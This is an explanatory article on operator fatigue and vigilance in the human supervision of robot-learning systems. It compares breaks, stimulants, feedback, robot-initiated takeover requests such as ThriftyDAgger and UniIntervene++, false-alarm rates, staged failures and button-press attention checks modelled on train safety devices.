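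During that overlap, it should be clear which of them is in charge. Sharpe and colleagues warn that when several people monitor a system, each may assume that someone else will catch a failure. They add that researchers have barely studied this in teams working with AI.

Swapping also makes tiredness harder to measure. If one operator always supervises the first hour and another the second, a change in performance could come from either the person or the time. Alternating who goes first each day would help separate the two.

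### Are scene resets already breaks?

Schumann and colleagues report that even very short pauses usually improve performance on continuous mental tasks. For example, they report that brief pauses reduce "mental blocks", unusually slow responses that can appear after five minutes of uninterrupted work. Manual resets may have some of the same effect, since the operator stops watching, moves around and handles real objects.

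However, Schumann and colleagues distinguish rest from preparation and from waiting when a person can't let go of the task. An operator who has six seconds to put a connector back in place is preparing for the next attempt. During an automatic reset, the operator may have nothing to do but still has to be ready when the arm starts again. These pauses could add up to well over an hour in a three-hour session without giving the operator any proper rest.

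A laboratory could test whether ordinary resets give operators enough rest by occasionally adding two minutes to a reset, with a countdown, and letting the operator look away. If takeover delays are shorter after these pauses than after ordinary resets, the ordinary resets are not enough. The laboratory would need to time the pauses at random, because operators would otherwise tend to take them when things were already going badly.

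### How long should a session be?

None of the robot studies described so far compared one session length with another, so they offer no tested limit. Their training times reflect how long a policy took to learn, and AgiBot's figure of about an hour at a 2D screen is the average time before operators reported discomfort.

In a simple version of such a trial, each operator could supervise a fixed policy for three hours on two different days, once without a break and once with ten minutes of rest after every 50 minutes. Half of the operators would start with the unbroken session. The robot would make the same planned mistakes at the same times on both days, with none during the breaks.

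Schumann and colleagues distinguish two effects of breaks that this trial could measure. The local effect is the change in performance from just before a break to just after it, and the global effect is the difference in how much performance declines over the whole session. A break that helped for ten minutes but left the third hour as bad as before would have a good local effect and almost no global one. Researchers who measured only the local effect would wrongly conclude that their schedule worked.

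Until somebody runs a trial like this, a laboratory has to use its judgement. A rest after about half an hour of quiet watching is a reasonable starting point, since most of the average decline in laboratory tasks has happened by then. An operator who steers most of the time may stay attentive longer, but could need a break sooner because of sore hands.

### Coffee, music, feedback and brain stimulation

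Caffeine and modafinil can both substantially reduce the vigilance decrement, but much of the evidence for modafinil in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) comes from small groups of pilots who stayed awake for 37 hours or more. That is weak evidence of how modafinil would affect a rested operator, and it isn't a good reason to give people drugs at work.

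The evidence for music is encouraging but weak. Al-Shargie and colleagues cite experiments in which background music improved detection, particularly on harder tasks, and one in which rock music worked better than easy listening. Other researchers suspect that people did better because they knew the songs. Music may also mask sounds an operator needs to hear, such as a motor straining or a plug clicking into place.

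Feedback has stronger support. In several experiments, people who learned about both their hits and their false alarms detected more signals, and some kept the benefit after the feedback stopped. False alarms are hard to identify in robot supervision, which makes feedback harder to provide, but operators could practise on recordings with known endings. The recordings should include enough failures, since people can learn from feedback that failures are rare and become more reluctant to respond, as the drivers in Kosovicheva and colleagues' study did.

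Financial incentives can also help. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, the prospect of a large monetary loss reduced the decrement most reliably, especially in people who had already done the task for ten minutes. Docking operators' pay for each missed failure would be a bad way to apply this because it would encourage needless takeovers.

Brain stimulation is the least practical option. It usually means passing a current of one or two milliamps through the scalp. Al-Shargie and colleagues describe one experiment in which it worked at least as well as caffeine on Mackworth's clock test, another in which it made responses worse, and a third in which it increased mind-wandering without changing accuracy or speed. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* (2025) recommends adding such methods to the training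 of remote operators, but says their effect on industrial safety needs more research. Because the results are so mixed, a robot laboratory has little reason to try stimulation before regular breaks.

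## Does it help if the robot asks for a takeover?

Breaks and rotation let an operator's attention recover, but somebody still has to watch the robot the rest of the time. In robot-gated supervision, a program monitors the robot and alerts the operator when the robot seems to need help. Whether that makes a long session easier depends on how well the program detects problems and on what the operator does between alerts.

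### How the program decides to call

The mechanism in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) is a good introduction to takeover requests, though later systems automate more of the work. In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder.

1. A person demonstrates the task 30 times. Five neural networks learn to imitate the demonstrations, each from a different random sample of them.
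2. At every time step, the software measures novelty, which is how much the five networks disagree about the next action. They tend to disagree in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.
3. Another network estimates Q, the chance that the robot will finish the task from its current position, with later success counting slightly less. Risk is 1 − Q.
4. The operator chooses a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. If the budget is 1 percent, the software sets the novelty threshold at a level that only 1 percent of the robot's past steps exceeded. It sets the risk threshold in the same way.
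5. When either measure passes its threshold, the software calls the operator, who takes control.
6. The software gives control back once the policy would do nearly the same as the operator and the risk is below the median for the robot's past steps.
7. After each attempt, the policy learns from the operator's actions, and the software recalculates the thresholds for calling.

The method needs both measures because a ring wedged against the cylinder may be in a familiar position that is still hard to escape. The trained policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts when the method used both measures, and in 49 when it used either one alone.

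The budget limits how often the robot can ask for a takeover but not how long each correction lasts. With a budget of 1 percent, the person controlled the robot for about 42 percent of the time steps during training, because each correction lasted 49 steps on average. With HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to take over, the figure was 17 percent. The HG-DAgger policy succeeded in only 57 of 100 attempts, but it had learned from far fewer human actions, so the comparison can't establish that the program chose better moments than the person did.

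### Ten people, three robots and a memory game

The researchers then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once as they threaded rings. With three robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously and had no game. Two of the robot-gated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, are older and request a takeover when the predicted difference between the policy's action and a person's is too large.

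| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Time spent steering | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Total time | 793 s | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s |
| Rings threaded | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people steered for about a third less time than with HG-DAgger, and the robots threaded nearly twice as many rings. People were also free to look away when they weren't steering. However, they were still busy, steering for 58 percent of the time.

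Participants rated mental demand and frustration, two of the six NASA-TLX scales, from 1 to 5. Both ratings were lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger also asks for takeovers, so being asked is not enough to make the work feel easier. It called 22 times in ten minutes, and participants complained that it kept asking for help in very similar situations. Participants rated the methods only after trying all four, so they had to remember how each one had felt.

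The researchers did not vary session length. Each method ran for 350 time steps, or 10 to 13 minutes, and all four together took about 44 minutes. The result shows that well-chosen calls can help a fairly fresh person look after three robots, but not whether that person would still answer promptly in the third hour. The card game was a change of task, not a rest, and in Helton and Russell's experiments a change of task restored attention less than rest did.

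### Programs that also make the corrections

Lin and colleagues went further in October 2026 with UniIntervene++, which decides when the robot needs help and usually provides the help itself. It can let the learning policy keep controlling the arm, have a correction program steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or have a task program carry out planned movements such as opening the gripper and retrying the grasp.

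A scheduler learns from experience how much reward each choice tends to bring, minus a penalty for using either kind of help. At intervals it makes the policy work unaided for a while, though a person can still take over for safety. Otherwise, a reliable helper could keep control indefinitely, and the policy would get little chance to practise or to show that it had improved.

The team compared it with HIL-SERL and two other automated systems on five tasks with a real arm.

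| System | Time steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

With UniIntervene++, people and programs together controlled the robot for 56 percent of the steps, about as much as people alone did with HIL-SERL. The robot still needed about as much help, but software provided nearly all of it. Some of the work may also have shifted to preparing task programs, because each task needs its own. When the team removed the task program on two of the tasks, the policies never succeeded.

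Lin and colleagues conclude that their system reduces human effort, but they measured only how many steps people controlled, not their workload or fatigue. On the ring task, training took 131 minutes and people steered for 0.3 percent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. If someone has to watch for the other two hours and ten minutes in case the arm does something dangerous, the job closely resembles Mackworth's clock test. That person would have little active fatigue but might have a great deal of passive fatigue. If the software can reliably stop the arm by itself, the person can leave, and the system does save them effort.

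Other researchers make similar assumptions. In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) have the operator's push on the SpaceMouse add to an already trained policy's movement instead of replacing it. They say this reduces workload and stress, but the three questions in their experiments concern success rates, learning speed and force sensing. Their operator still watches every attempt, partly because the camera images don't always show whether a plug is fully in. Smith and colleagues measured the workload of a similar shared-control method, BlenDAgger, but the result was inconclusive.

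### When the program is confidently wrong

A program may not call the operator because it doesn't detect the failure. In one of Lin and colleagues' recordings, the AutoSERL robot closed its gripper without catching the ring. The recovery program put the arm back on the demonstrated path, and the arm then moved to the target without the ring. Its path was correct, so a program that checked only the path would not have called anyone.

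Novelty has a similar weakness. The five networks in ThriftyDAgger learn from the same person's demonstrations, so they may all agree on the same mistake. During training with ThriftyDAgger, 10 of 86 attempts failed even though a person was available to help. Some of the ten may have failed because a correction ended too early or took too long. An attentive person watching one robot did better with HG-DAgger, where all 83 attempts succeeded.

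An operator who is playing cards has almost no chance of noticing a failure that the monitoring program misses. In human-gated supervision, a tired operator might glance up and see it. A laboratory should therefore judge a monitoring program by how many failures both it and the operator miss, and compare that with how many operators miss when they watch the robot themselves.

### Most calls are false when failures are rare

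Suppose a robot makes 180 attempts an hour. Its monitoring program calls on 90 percent of the attempts that need help and, by mistake, on 10 percent of those that don't. If p is the share of attempts that need help, H is the program's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, then

share of calls that are false = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp]

| Attempts that need help | Correct calls per hour | False calls per hour | Share of calls that are false |
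|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97 | 7 | 7% |
| 5% | 8 | 17 | 68% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 18 | 92% |

The program is equally accurate in all three rows. Early in training, the operator can trust almost every call, but once the policy fails on only one attempt in twenty, two calls in three are needless. An operator who has answered a dozen needless calls may reasonably start to delay answering.

Ignoring calls can cancel out the benefit of having them. In the earlier example of an operator who watched without help, the last hour contained nine failures and the operator corrected 6.3 of them. This program calls the operator for 8.1 of the nine. If the operator can't tell which calls are genuine without looking, they must answer at least 78 percent of all calls to do as well as they did without help. The students who supervised four drones with unreliable software agreed with it less often as the two hours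 went on, which suggests that trust can decline within a session. However, they were judging the software's answers, not deciding whether to respond to an alarm.

Raising the threshold at which the program calls the operator reduces false alarms but causes more misses. If the program's ability to tell failures from successes stays the same, cutting its false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent reduces its hit rate from 90 to 59 percent. With 5 percent of attempts failing, only about a quarter of the calls would be false, but the program would miss nearly four of the nine failures each hour.

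A fixed budget makes this problem easy to overlook. ThriftyDAgger's thresholds depend on how novel or risky a step is compared with the robot's earlier steps, not on how many attempts fail. An attempt at the ring task takes roughly 100 steps, so a budget of 1 percent produces about one call per attempt. That rate is reasonable for a beginner policy but far too high for one that rarely fails. ThriftyDAgger suggests lowering the budget once the robot is in normal use, and a laboratory could start doing so during training.

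### The cost of being interrupted

*ThriftyDAgger* defines the burden on the operator as

burden = number of calls × (time lost in switching + length of the correction)

In the ring study, SafeDAgger made 22.1 calls with 234 steps of steering in total, and ThriftyDAgger made 7.9 calls with 179 steps. SafeDAgger's burden would be about 30 percent higher than ThriftyDAgger's if switching took no time, and about 76 percent higher if each call added ten steps of switching. A few long corrections can therefore be less of a burden than many short ones, even when total steering is similar.

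The formula gives no weight to watching, so someone who watches a faultless robot for three hours counts as having no burden. It is sensible for comparing robot-gated methods with each other, but it leaves out the main burden of human-gated supervision, and the burden of watching in any system that still needs a person to look out for danger.

When the robot calls for a takeover, the operator spends much less time noticing the problem but needs extra time to understand the scene. An operator who has been looking at playing cards must work out which robot needs help, whether the gripper is holding anything and how the arm got there. The ring simulation waited for a keypress whenever a person was in control, so a participant could think for five seconds without the simulation advancing. A real arm that can stop and hold its position gives the operator nearly the same time to think, unless something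 else is still moving, such as a towel sliding off the table. Replaying the seconds before the call might save time, though the operator would have to watch the replay before acting.

### Should the person or the robot start the takeover?

Mobile-robot researchers have compared these arrangements directly. A robot with variable autonomy can switch between driving itself and following a remote operator's controls. In a human-initiated system the operator decides when to switch, and in a robot-initiated system the robot does.

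*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), a Bar-Ilan University study, compared robot-initiated and human-initiated switching in a simulated office. Participants either steered the robot or monitored it while doing a second task. They were more efficient and reported a lower workload when the robot initiated the switch than when they did, but they felt less aware of what was going on around the robot.

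This trade-off fits the ring study and suggests the right choice depends on what happens after the robot asks for a takeover. Poor awareness matters little if the robot stops and waits, because the operator can spend a few seconds catching up. It matters more if the robot keeps moving or the operator has to judge whether it could recover by itself. The Bar-Ilan participants rated their own awareness, so their ratings may not match how much they knew. The study compared ways of switching but did not compare early and late parts of a session.

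Letting the operator choose the control mode seems to help. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, ran two experiments inspired by disaster response, one with a simulated robot and the other with a real one. People who could switch modes when they wanted navigated better than people restricted to a single mode, such as steering all the time. The researchers' own system is mixed-initiative, meaning that the software can also switch modes. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes a search-and-rescue experiment with both arrangements, switching by the operator alone and mixed-initiative switching, in which operators also had a demanding second task.

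A mixed-initiative system, in which the operator can take over at any time and the program can also request a takeover, would suit many robot laboratories. An alert operator could catch some of the problems the program misses, but only by continuing to watch. If operators came to rely on the requests and looked away, the system would in practice be robot-gated, with takeovers happening only when the program requested them.

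### An alert that made people wait

A signal can also keep an operator from stepping in too soon. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied remote operators monitoring automated vehicles. The display showed how long a vehicle had been stationary, and a visual alert appeared after ten seconds. Operators became more likely to intervene when the researchers removed the alert on some occasions, although the researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

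The explanation in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* is that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle stops, and that clear information about its state reassures them that they can wait. That is plausible, but the operators may also have learned to wait for the alert instead of judging for themselves, and suspected a fault when it didn't appear. Operators who waited for the alert would be slow to respond whenever it failed, whereas reassured operators would still notice a vehicle in real trouble.

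A similar display could help with a learning robot, since the people Teegavarapu and colleagues studied tended to take over when the robot stalled. A timer might show that the arm has been stuck for two seconds and that, under the current policy, it usually frees itself within three. The timing would need to be more precise than on the vehicle display, because some robot attempts last only nine seconds. If operators then stepped in less often, they would have fewer interruptions but also less to do during quiet spells.

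### Staged failures

Another approach keeps the operator watching and adds failures to watch for. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a robot laboratory, the software could occasionally close the gripper in the wrong place on purpose and record whether the operator stepped in.

Staged failures should counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. If 5 percent of ordinary attempts need help and the software turns 28 of the 180 attempts in an hour into staged failures, about 20 percent of all attempts need help. With a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5, an operator who minimises total errors, as in the earlier calculation, would then miss 24 percent of failures instead of 47 percent.

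The gain in real corrections is smaller because the staged attempts replace ordinary ones, leaving 7.6 real failures in the hour instead of nine. The operator would correct about 5.8 of them, compared with 4.8 without staging, and would make roughly four more needless takeovers. One extra real correction an hour is a poor result for 28 staged attempts. Staging makes more sense where a missed failure could cause damage, or where the staged corrections are themselves useful for training.

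Staged corrections might be useful for HG-DAgger if the policy could plausibly end up in the same position. But they would greatly outnumber real ones, so the policy could become very good at recovering from the failures the software can produce. The laboratory should label staged corrections in the data and check whether training works better with or without them.

Staged failures also have to resemble real ones. If the software always opens the gripper in mid-air, operators will learn to spot an open gripper and may still overlook a slightly crooked grasp. Becker and colleagues' experiment with two shapes also suggests that frequent staged failures of one kind might not help operators notice a rare failure of another kind.

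The most reliable use of staged failures may be measurement. The software has the exact start time of each one, so it can record the takeover delay and count the misses without anyone reviewing video. Like the frequent emergencies in driving experiments, staged failures may also keep operators alert, which would be an advantage here.

### Is the operator still paying attention?

A simpler precaution is to ask the operator to press a button now and then. Railways have decades of experience with such checks, and that experience isn't encouraging. On German trains, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must release it briefly at least every 35 seconds. A lamp comes on after 30 seconds without a release, a horn sounds after 32.5, and the train brakes automatically if the driver still doesn't respond.

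In *The SIFA train function safety circuit*, Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) found that people could operate this device's pedal while drifting in and out of light sleep. Participants spent 160 minutes in a dark, silent chamber with their eyes closed and had nothing to do but operate the pedal. In the sample recordings, a short burst of arousal around each release interrupted brain activity typical of light sleep, and then sleep could return. One person kept up a steady rhythm this way without triggering any warnings.

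The chamber was an extreme setting, and the researchers published examples without counting how often this happened. But Peter and colleagues had also tested the device on people driving cars at night, and their driving got visibly worse while they continued to operate the pedal satisfactorily. Some of the roughly 50 train drivers the team interviewed described drivers who snored or whose heads dropped but who still released the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. Drivers said the movement became second nature after several months.

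In the simulator experiment by Bosch and colleagues, sleepier drivers also did not miss more reminders than less sleepy ones. Mok writes that pressing an acknowledgement button easily becomes routine and does not detect distraction or microsleep (a few seconds of sleep).

Haworth, Regan and Larsson describe a 1997 collision between two freight trains in New South Wales. The crew of one train had to press a button at least once every 60 seconds. They passed signals at danger but kept pressing the button until they could no longer avoid the crash. One accident can't show how often this happens, but it does show that people can respond correctly to the check and still miss a danger signal.

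A robot laboratory could still use a button to detect an operator who has left the room or fallen deeply asleep, since pausing an arm is much less disruptive than stopping a train. The checks would have to be frequent, because with one every 60 seconds, a robot that makes an attempt every 15 seconds could fail four times before anyone noticed the operator was gone.

A check of whether the operator is attending to the robot only works if the operator has to look at the robot to answer it. The software could prompt the operator at irregular intervals to report whether the gripper is holding a part, and compare the answer with the gripper's sensors. A staged failure also tests attention, without a separate question, because the operator has to see what the arm is doing to respond.
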